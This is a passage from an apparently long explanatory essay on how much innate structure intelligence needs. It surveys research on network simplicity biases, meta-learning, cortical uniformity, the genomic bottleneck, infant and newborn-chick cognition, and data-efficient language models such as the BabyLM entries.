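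Goldblum and colleagues tested how general the preference for simplicity is. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks did well even though their built-in assumptions about pictures were no use on this data, and the compression bound accounted for most of their accuracy. They also found that the probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to generate it.

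Their most relevant result for the special-sauce question is that untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier language model, were more likely to produce simple sequences than complicated ones, even though their weights were random. So some useful bias comes with the architecture and random initialisation and doesn't have to be copied from a brain. But the simplicity in this test was mostly repetition, which falls far short of a bias towards representing the world in terms of objects and causes.

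Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these explanations rely too heavily on "simplicity". Classical theory proves that a small class of hypotheses protects against overfitting, but they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual hypothesis to success on new data. Simplicity also depends on the language of description. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but they can match any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly point out that any set of weights is a preference for short descriptions in some language.

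This is consistent with Wilson's bound, which contains a term for complexity, because the bound holds for any weights chosen in advance, including weights that favour ugly functions. The bound gives a good guarantee only when a heavily weighted function also fits the data. Whether the functions that networks favour fit real data is an empirical question, and so far they have fitted a wide range of problems. A forecaster can use that fact without knowing why it is true, but then has less reason to assume that the same bias is good enough for running a company or doing original science.

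### Learning the bias from earlier tasks

A learner can also get its bias from other data. In pretraining, engineers train a network on a large, general body of data and then use the resulting weights as the starting point for a specific task. Meta-learning trains the network to be good at learning new tasks. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes this as inference at two levels, in which the network learns what tasks of a given kind tend to be like and uses that as its prior for the next one. In the bound, earlier tasks raise P(h) for the kinds of pattern that recur, so the next task needs fewer examples.

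A learner can't get all of its bias from earlier learning. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no free lunch also applies to sequences of tasks, so experience with earlier problems is no guide to the next one unless the learner already has some bias about how problems resemble each other. They imagine creatures that each follow one fixed rule from birth and die if it gives a wrong answer. If every possible rule is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution must therefore have started with some bias, perhaps because chemistry produces simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

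McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, show how to give a network a chosen bias without changing its architecture. They started with a program that invents artificial languages by combining basic operations such as "one or more copies of", with short definitions more likely than long ones. They then put an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one symbol at a time, through 25,000 rounds of meta-learning. In each round, they trained a copy of the network on strings from one invented language and tested it on other strings from that language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better.

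McCoy and Griffiths tested the meta-trained network on 56 artificial languages, with between 1 and 10,000 examples of each. It came close to the performance of a symbolic learning program with the bias written in by hand. An otherwise identical network that started from random weights needed about ten times as many examples as the symbolic program. The meta-trained network took at most five minutes per language, compared with between one minute and seven days for the symbolic program.

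The researchers then trained both networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The meta-trained network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of less than half a percent. The gap was often larger with less text, which fits the idea that a prior matters most when data are scarce. The meta-trained network also handled deeply nested phrases better in most of their tests.

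Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that the network acquired a good starting point rather than a real prior. When they trained it longer on a language, its predictions for new strings got worse. The original score also counted only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which would have been in the training examples. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the longest with 16 As, the network could tell where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As. With a hundred times as many examples, it reached 45. The symbolic program had found the actual rule, which works for any length.

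That is a serious limit, although 38 is still more than twice the longest example. The limit also fits the finding of Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, that meta-training seems to give networks particular mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general bias toward simplicity. Training on a single language could help as much as training on 5,000 if that language forced the network to develop a useful mechanism.

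The experiment is relevant to the special-sauce debate because it shows that training can give two networks with the same architecture very different biases. But McCoy and Griffiths still had to choose the basic operations, so their design knowledge entered through the training data instead of the architecture.

### What the theorems leave to experiment

These results are about how many examples a learner needs, and they mostly ignore how much computation it needs. With unlimited computation, very little would need to be built in. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal learner that considers every possible program, gives shorter ones more weight, and can look up any information its designers have. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code already contains extra information about the data. They suggest that with infinite computation even Plato might have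 discovered the transformer, but no real computer can run this learner.

A learner with enough data may still lack the computation to learn from it. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, review many problems in which the data contain the answer but no known fast algorithm can find it. One is finding a hidden group of people who all know each other, in a network where any other two people know each other with probability one half. In a network of a million people, the data are enough to identify a group of somewhat more than 40, but known fast algorithms need a group of roughly 1,000.

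So theory rules out a learner with no bias, but it doesn't require the bias to be long, specific to a subject or written by hand. Much of the special sauce may be whatever makes learning practical, and only experiments can show how much of that today's networks lack. Even for the transformer, Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

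## How much evolution wired into the brain

Both sides of the special-sauce debate use the human brain as evidence. If the brain learns nearly everything with one simple procedure, engineers may need little more than a similar one, but if evolution gave each part of the brain its own design, engineers may have many designs to find. Most of the argument is about the neocortex, which handles perception, language and planning.

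### One circuit, many uses

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex runs the same basic procedure. The areas for sight, touch, movement and language have the same layers, cell types and connections, and the differences are often so subtle that trained anatomists disagree about them. Mountcastle thought that an area becomes visual or auditory because of what it connects to. He treated the cortical column as the basic unit. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) describes the larger columns as bundles of about 60,000 cells with a thousand times as many connections, most no longer than a couple of millimetres.

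Zhu reviewed the evidence in *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020) and found much of it compelling. Blind people can learn to see with their tongues, and some use their visual cortex to read Braille or interpret echoes. Cats that see only horizontal edges early in life can't make out vertical ones later. One man lost the left half of his brain to surgery at age five, yet he has above-average intelligence, graduated from college and held a steady job.

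Zhu also considered a rival explanation, that the cortex might have one hard-coded response to visual data and another to sound. Stem cells work in a similar way. They start out much alike and become skin or muscle depending on where they are, but the genes contain separate instructions for each outcome. Zhu once thought this was the most likely explanation, but he changed his mind because deep learning, a single general method, did well at recognising images, producing speech and playing Go.

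That is a reasonable argument about the brain, but a forecaster who believes in a uniform cortex because neural networks have succeeded can't also use it as independent evidence that they will keep succeeding.

### Rewired ferrets and blind adults

In the best-known experiments, on newborn ferrets, researchers destroyed a midbrain area that normally receives signals from the eyes and cut the pathway that carries sound to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay station that feeds the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, and they formed a map of the visual field. Dean and colleagues add that the cells' preferred angles were arranged in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex.

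The ferrets could use this cortex to see. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up in which rewired animals learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals still detected lights after researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway, but lost most of this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

Makin and Krakauer think neuroscientists have read too much into such results. An animal can notice a light without using a map of line angles, so the experiment doesn't show that the ferrets used their new map. The visual and auditory areas were also already similar, and nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had grown into the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure. Cases like the man with half a brain don't persuade them either, because in most people the right hemisphere already helps to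 process language, and most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities.

Makin and Krakauer argue against the idea that a patch of cortex can switch to a new kind of computation, but Mountcastle's hypothesis doesn't require such a switch. They explain the ferret results by a generic operation that both areas perform whatever the input. Mountcastle would have predicted something close to this, at least for the areas that receive signals from the senses.

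Blindness is harder to explain in this way. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review two sets of findings. In the first, some areas keep their usual function but take a new input. For example, an area that responds to moving objects in sighted people responds to moving sounds in blind people. In the second, parts of the visual cortex in people born blind also take part in language and mathematics. These parts respond more strongly to sentences with complex grammar, and stronger responses are associated with better performance on grammar tasks. Makin and Krakauer suspect that blindness only amplifies inputs that everybody has. Xiao and colleagues reply that amplification doesn't seem enough to explain responses that depend on the task and its difficulty.

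Experience builds on structure that is already there, though. Even in people born without eyes, connections among the visual areas follow the layout of the visual field. According to *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary ‘visual’ cortex*, blind people who navigate by echoes seem to use this layout to map where sounds come from, while blind people in the comparison group had no such map.

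Seeing also shapes the cortex. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured which brain areas are active together at rest in 475 newborns, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In newborns and blind adults, activity in the secondary visual areas was more strongly correlated with activity in the prefrontal cortex than with activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement. In sighted adults, the reverse was true. Correlated activity doesn't show what an area computes, but this result is hard to reconcile with the view that the adult pattern is in place at birth.

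### What exactly might be uniform

"Uniform" can mean several things. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone, then a neuroscientist at MIT, distinguishes three possibilities:

- **A common computation.** Every area processes its data in the same way at every moment.
- **A common learning rule.** Every area adjusts its connections in the same way, but the areas can end up computing very different things. Artificial networks work like this, since backpropagation trains all of their parts.
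- **A common interface.** Areas exchange signals in a shared format, while their circuits and learning rules are specialised.

Marblestone considered the common interface the most plausible and the common computation the least plausible. The learning rule matters most for AI, because if the cortex has a single powerful one, an engineer with an equivalent rule can leave the individual computations to training. If areas share only an interface, the engineer may need to design each one separately.

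Even if the cortex followed a single rule, that rule might not explain the rest of the brain. The basal ganglia are heavily involved in decisions and learning from reward, the thalamus in routing information, and the hippocampus in memory and navigation. Marblestone said he would still call the number of basic processes small if it were 20 or 30, because neuroscientists could hope to understand them all. A forecaster might not consider 30 small, although AI researchers already have working versions of some, such as learning from reward.

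Marblestone, Gary Marcus and Thomas Dean had earlier argued against uniformity in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014). They wrote that after nearly four decades, neuroscientists still had no consensus on whether a standard cortical circuit exists. In the emails, Marblestone added that evolution often copies a structure and then modifies the copy. Hands and feet develop from related but different genetic programs, and cortical areas may differ in the same way, too subtly for the brain maps of the time to show. Some differences are already visible. For instance, only a few areas contain large, fast-conducting spindle cells.

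The 2014 essay also used AI as evidence, because deep learning was then good at recognising speech and images but had made little progress on reasoning and language. That evidence no longer holds, since language models now do both. Most of these models consist of one type of block stacked many times, so a repetitive architecture can support language and reasoning in a machine, whether or not the cortex has one.

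For *Survey on cortical uniformity*, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos asked neuroscientists for their views, writing to 135 invited speakers from two conferences and getting six replies. Respondents were split on whether the cortex repeats a few simple structures, but leaned towards the view that each area has its own building blocks. Most thought that the genome doesn't directly specify how each area processes information. All six thought that even a rough understanding of the neocortex would require studying each area in depth. These answers are compatible if areas learn in similar ways but end up doing different things, though six replies are very weak evidence of what the field thinks.

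### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks this debate gives learning too much credit. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species digs like its biological parents. Zador suggests that even the cleverest algorithm that works without labelled examples may be unable to learn such skills from so little experience.

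Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, show how much behaviour can come from wiring alone. They turned a map of one fruit fly's brain and nerve cord into a simulation of 172,433 neurons, took the cell properties from an earlier model, and trained nothing. In a simulated body, the network reached 95% of 32 odour sources across nine arenas with walls. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number of connections per neuron, and a random walk reached 7%.

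The team supplied fixed rules that turned smells into nerve signals and motor signals into steps. They tested 15 pathways with known roles, and only seven met every criterion. Some of the other eight needed features that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as electrical links between cells. The map came from an adult, so experience may have shaped some of the wiring.

A genome could encode innate wiring by listing every connection, but only in small animals. Identifying one target among N neurons takes log₂N bits. Zador assumes the human brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, so the list would need about 37 × 10¹⁴ bits. The same calculation can be applied to the fly's 11.75 million connections. The roundworm has so few neurons that its genome could encode a complete grid of which neurons connect to which.

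| Animal | Neurons | Bits needed to list the connections | Bits in the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 90 thousand | 200 million |
| Fruit fly | 172,000 | 200 million | 360 million |
| Human | 100 billion | 3.7 million billion | 6.2 billion |

The human genome is about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain, even if all of it were used for that. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Whatever evolution contributed to the brain's wiring therefore has to pass from parent to child as compressed rules.

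Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples is to find the network that best plays Go, given the game's rules. This is a training objective, and following it takes an enormous amount of learning. So we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the genome contains mostly compressed instincts or mostly instructions for building a learner.

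Either way, the rules may be hard to read in the genome. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. They argue that genes act together to make some outcomes more likely than others, and that no stretch of DNA holds the plan for one process. This suggests that engineers can't simply look up the brain's design in its DNA.

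### Networks grown from a small genome

Zador and his colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works without training. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they used a small network to stand in for the genome and a large one for the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

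The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They then reset the large network's weights to the small one's approximation and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the case of recognising handwritten digits.

After ordinary training, the large digit network, which had 636,010 adjustable numbers, got 98% of new digits right. A genome of 1,973 numbers, a 322-fold compression, produced a network that got 94% right with no further training, while random guessing gets 10%. A genome of 613 numbers still gave 79%. On a harder task with colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% for the fully trained network. In the video game *BeamRider*, performance stayed close to the trained level even at 3,570-fold compression.

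The compressed networks started out better than a network with random weights, but on the photographs they learned no faster from there. Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome from the digit task slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, while one from the photographs was as good a start for reading house numbers as the full set of trained weights. In a simulated running task, the compressed networks adapted to stronger gravity much faster than uncompressed ones, which had learned tricks such as sliding along on their backs.

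Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their networks read a stream of zeros and ones and report, for example, whether the last 40 digits contain an odd number of ones. Remembering one more digit takes one more module. If researchers train the links between modules directly, each new module of 80 neurons adds 6,400 weights. A small generator network can produce all the links instead, and its size hardly changes as the task gets longer. Networks with small modules also withstood random changes to these links better when a generator had produced them. But some generators took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting weights.

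These compressions are far short of 600,000-fold, but the genome doesn't have to encode a finished adult brain, because people learn so much after birth.

Zador concludes that AI should borrow more of the brain's wiring principles. He thinks that what people call general intelligence fits human abilities so closely that only a machine structured like a brain could have it. He points out that an aeroplane, unlike some birds, can't dive into the water to catch a fish. But he wrote that neural networks couldn't match a four-year-old at language or reasoning, and language models have since done so without a brain-like structure. His argument is stronger for physical skills such as building a nest.

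The bottleneck supports Shorty's view of how much information is built in, since everything evolution supplied has to fit into a genome that takes up less storage than many video games. It doesn't show how hard the rules are to find. Shuvaev's team found theirs by training networks first and compressing them afterwards, so nobody had to work the rules out by hand. Evolution can't do this, because what an animal learns doesn't change its genes.

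Developers can copy a trained network's weights in full, so they don't need the genomic bottleneck. An AI also doesn't have to survive a childhood, so instincts that are essential to a colt could be of little use in AI, unless those instincts also make later learning faster or more general.

### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a theory that combines a general-purpose cortex with a great deal of evolved structure. As Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts out producing little that is useful, rather like a network with random weights, and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly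 hardwired, controls inborn reflexes, and sends the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

A reward for having offspring would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied many intermediate rewards, for things like food, warmth, play and company. On this view, the learning parts of squirrel and human brains have much the same structure. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other mainly because the steering parts of their brains reward different things.

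The steering part can't contain concepts such as "respected colleague", yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. Byrnes suggests that circuits in the learning part, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when it senses slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor learns which thoughts tend to come before laughter, and over the years it starts responding to more abstract situations, such as jokes. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits.

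If Byrnes is right, much of what evolution wired into the brain concerns motivation and adds little to ability. This would support Kokotajlo's suggestion that a lot of the brain's complexity is there to give people the right goals.

Motives affect what a learner experiences, so the division isn't completely clean. A child who likes faces, voices and exploring gets much better training data than one without these interests. Some of the steering part may therefore count as special sauce for a machine that has to gather its own experience. A language model depends on it less, since its training text comes from people who already had these interests. Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence.

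Marblestone's main anatomical evidence is a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what we would expect if a complicated system trained a simple learning system. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could account for much of the variety. Marblestone also mentions that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different teaching signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. He says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

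### Are human brains scaled-up primate brains?

If humans outthink chimpanzees mainly because they have more of the same brain tissue, then scale can at least make an existing kind of intelligence much more powerful. Dean and colleagues report that the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky thinks the biggest difference is simply that humans have three times as many neurons. He attributes this to genes that control how many rounds of cell division occur in the fetal brain.

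Dean and colleagues mostly agree. Humans don't seem to have any cortical areas that apes lack. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are important for human language, have counterparts in apes. The cortex is modular, so adding neurons helps, much as adding transistors helps a computer chip whose design can use them. The extra neurons might let people keep track of more levels of nesting at once, as in a sentence within a sentence or a belief about someone else's belief.

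The match isn't perfect. Spindle cells are larger and more numerous in humans than in other apes, and researchers have identified more than a hundred genes that are more active in the human cortex than in the chimpanzee's. Dean and colleagues guess that the areas for language and vision and the prefrontal cortex differ in ways that extra cell division can't explain. They also mention neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly's suggestion that the critical difference may be people's motivation to spend so much time learning and sharing what they learn. In Byrnes's terms, that would be a change to the steering part.

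Even if scale explains the whole step from ape to human, engineers still need something equivalent to the ape. Zador thinks most of the special sauce evolved long before apes did. He sees no evidence that human brains use any basic principle that mouse brains lack, and the basic layout of the neocortex was already in place about 100 million years ago. If he is right, an AI with the intelligence of a mouse might be only a small step from human level.

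Intelligence may not require a neocortex, though. Birds lack the six-layered neocortex found in mammals, and their ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago. Yet crows and parrots use tools and solve some problems about as well as monkeys do. So at least two quite different brain layouts can support fairly advanced intelligence, which suggests that engineers don't have to copy the mammalian one exactly.

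## Infants, newborn animals and networks given comparable data

Children learn to talk after hearing fewer than 100 million words, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. People who think AI needs a lot of special sauce often cite this gap as evidence that brains have something networks lack. Researchers have tested the idea by training networks on roughly what a child or a newly hatched chick experiences and checking what the networks learn.

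### How large the gap is

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and 30 to 40 million at most by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an average of 350 million by college age. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains 18.5 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). The table assumes 1.3 tokens per word.

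| Learner or text | Words | Compared with a 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Child of three | 40 million at most | 0.4 |
| Child of 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| College-age adult | 350 million | 3.5 |
| GPT-3's training | 230 billion | 2,300 |
| FineWeb | 14 trillion | 140,000 |

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train models on limited text, gives the usual estimate that language models need three or four orders of magnitude more data than children. That fits models of GPT-3's generation. A model trained on all of FineWeb would get five orders of magnitude more data than a child. Developers use that much text because it keeps improving their models, so the gap doesn't show how much a model needs to match a child at any particular skill.

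Models also learn far more facts than any one person knows, so some of the extra text goes toward learning those facts. Children hear words in a setting that helps explain them, while a language model gets only the text.

The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* finds none of the common explanations for the gap satisfactory. One is that children take in huge amounts of data through their other senses. The essay replies that most of this data is redundant, since the view of a room hardly changes from second to second, and that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who just counts bits, but a blind child still has touch, hearing and a body, so the reply doesn't show that the senses contribute little.

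Another explanation is that children choose what to look at and ask about, which could in theory cut the data they need enormously. The essay points out that they often choose badly, for instance by watching the same video hundreds of times.

Size may also matter. Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain has nearly 600 times as many connections as GPT-3 has weights. If size accounts for much of the gap, bigger networks would close part of it without a new design.

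Evolution may have supplied the rest. The genome is far too small to store the missing text, so evolution would have to have supplied biases that let a child learn more from each word. Some of that advantage seems to develop during childhood. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* found that children learn words more and more efficiently as they grow, whereas language models don't speed up, even when trained on speech addressed to children.

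### The case for innate core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has long argued that infants have a few specialised systems, which she calls core knowledge, for thinking about objects, agents, number and space. Infants can't answer questions, so experimenters show them two similar scenes, one physically impossible, and treat a longer look at the impossible one as a sign of surprise.

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards, like a drawbridge, towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped against it. In Karen Wynn's 1992 experiment on number, five-month-olds watched a hand put a second doll behind a screen that already hid one. They looked longer if the screen then dropped to reveal only one doll. Amanda Woodward tested infants' ideas about agents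 by showing them a hand that always reached for the same toy. They looked longer when it then reached for a different one. In a study of spatial reasoning, Linda Hermer and Spelke found that disoriented toddlers used the shape of a room to search for a hidden toy and ignored the colour of its walls.

These experiments can't show that the expectations are innate, because a five-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has already watched the world for about 1,500 hours. Infants may also look longer at a scene simply because they like how it looks, although experimenters reduce this problem by first showing them similar scenes until they lose interest.

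Newborn chicks allow a stricter test, because researchers can control everything the chicks see from hatching. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that chicks expect hidden objects to keep existing even when their surroundings give them evidence against this. It's hard to see how they could have learned this after hatching.

Newborn animals may have learned the ability before birth, though. Waves of spontaneous activity cross an animal's retina before it can see, and these could serve as practice data. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that networks given simulated prenatal experience develop an organisation similar to that of newborn visual systems. If animals work this way, the genes only have to describe how to generate the practice data, which could take much less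 information than describing the ability itself.

### Training a network on a chick's view

In an earlier study, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two display screens. During the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object, often from a new angle, while the other showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so Wood could test recognition by recording which screen they stayed near. They recognised their object from all 11 new viewpoints.

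Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine and used a moving virtual camera to record 80,000 small images for each of the chicks' four rearing conditions. They then trained vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and have to learn how the patches relate. Each network was trained to represent images from the same 300 milliseconds in similar ways, and other images differently. The trained networks recognised the objects at least as well as the chicks did.

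Chicks may also be learning from a lot of data. If their visual system updates ten times a second, as the researchers assume, a chick that sleeps half the time takes in about 430,000 images on its first day. The networks had fewer images but went through them 100 times.

The researchers still supplied the training rule, which they chose because chicks seem to learn from timing, and they decided how the camera moved. To get an answer out of the network, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on labelled images of both objects. In the main test, these images covered 11 of the 12 viewpoints. The chicks got no labels and had never seen the second object before the test. But the networks still did about as well as the chicks when the labelled images came from a single viewpoint, and they beat chance with no labels at all, so the labels probably don't explain most of the result.

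Pandey and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, which did 7.3% better than the transformers. So built-in assumptions about pictures were useful for this task but not necessary.

### Learning physics from video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a network the same kind of test that psychologists give infants. Their network, V-JEPA, learns by predicting blanked-out parts of videos. One part of the system turns video into a more abstract representation, another predicts the representation of the missing part instead of every pixel, and the two parts are trained together. The researchers then showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and used its prediction error as a measure of surprise.

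V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on one set of tests, 66% on another and 62% on a third, compared with 50% for guessing on all three. Without being taught about objects, it had learned that they continue to exist when hidden, move along continuous paths and keep their shape. It did little or no better than an untrained network at detecting when objects changed colour, passed through each other or collided in impossible ways. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, and the network can only process three or four seconds of video at a time.

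One version trained on 128 hours of instructional video, under a tenth of what a five-month-old has seen, and still scored above 70% on every property in the first set of tests. But the researchers replayed the video about 2,000 times, so the network processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. Instructional videos are also much easier to learn from than what a baby sees, because somebody has pointed the camera at the action.

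Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used 868 hours of video from cameras on the heads of 34 children aged about five months to five years. Their network receives one whole frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Since the first frame already shows what everything looks like, the visible parts of the second mainly provide information about what has moved. To find an object, the researchers shift one small patch of it in the input and see what else moves in the network's prediction.

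The network was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It tracked motion and outlined objects nearly as well as specialised systems trained on labelled data. It also scored close to 100% on most predictions about what happens when a hand moves an object, but this test was lenient because a prediction only had to be closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the recordings only once and in order of the child's age.

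V-JEPA's successor also scored close to 100% on the hand test after training on a large video collection, but not after training on the children's recordings. So Garrido's result may depend partly on good footage. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises a broader doubt about whether any amount of watching is enough.

Besides the architecture and the learning rule, Aw and colleagues built in a short procedure for extracting each ability, such as shifting a patch. They suggest that evolution may have wired similar procedures into the brain, and that these are compact enough to fit through Zador's genomic bottleneck. The choice of what to hide also mattered a lot, since the network did much worse when the researchers hid equal parts of both frames. This kind of special sauce takes very little information to describe, but people still had to discover it.

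The network doesn't learn what things are called. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues trained another network to learn words by matching video frames with what people were saying at the time. They used 61 hours of head-camera video from one child between the ages of six and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People had transcribed the speech first, so the network didn't have to pick words out of a stream of sound.

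Even wariness of heights may not need its own innate system. One-year-olds avoid the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass that extends over a drop. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), a network trained on infant-like visual input also classed the shallow side as safe and avoided the deep side.

These experiments don't show that infants learn these things in the same way, because an ability that a network can learn may still be innate in infants. For engineers, it's enough that a network can learn it. But the experiments mostly cover objects, depth and motion, and they don't test number or agents, which make up half of Spelke's list.

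### Language from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025 it has also limited the total number of words a model sees in training, counting repeats, to ten times those amounts. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) justifies this limit by saying that no child hears the same material dozens or hundreds of times. Children who rewatch videos do roughly that, though presumably not with everything they hear.

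The models do best at grammar. Some of the 2025 entries did about as well as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, which tests whether a model rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. In the smaller track, where models train on 10 million words, the best score among the leading 2026 entries was 73%, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *Reading Without a Reader* gives 74% for a small conventional model trained on about 23,000 times as many words. The two test set-ups may differ in detail, but for grammar, most of the famous gap seems to come from how people usually train models.

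The models did much worse on other tests in the same 2026 ranking. They scored 36% to 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing gets 37.5%, and 17% to 29% on keeping track of where objects are after several moves. *Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. More data improved their grammar acceptably but did less for their grasp of meaning and their knowledge of the world.

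Part of the reason may be that children don't learn physics from conversation. Networks trained on video pick up some of the physical knowledge that these language models lack. Training on both is the obvious remedy, but it hasn't worked well so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that none of the entries that added images beat the organisers' own models. Only one team entered the image-and-text track in 2025, and it didn't beat the organisers' models either. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held the entrants back.

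BabyLM models are also less flexible than large language models, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models can't do this reliably. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times the number of words in the larger BabyLM track. A child can follow a new game after a couple of demonstrations, so this shortfall may matter more than the one in common sense.

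Ideas borrowed from child development haven't helped much. Many teams ordered the training text from easy to hard, but the best results came from changes to the architecture or the training objective. In the 100-million-word track, no 2025 entry beat the previous year's winner overall.

### Getting more out of the same text

AI companies have their own reasons to want better data efficiency. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3%, while the compute developers use for pretraining quadruples.

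The simplest remedy is to use the same text again. About four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, according to earlier work that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises, and after that the benefit fades quickly. With 200 million tokens of web text, Kim and colleagues found that too many passes, or too large a network, eventually made predictions worse, because the network was memorising its training text. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, a steady pull on all the weights towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual strength. Larger networks then kept improving, roughly according to this formula:

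L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

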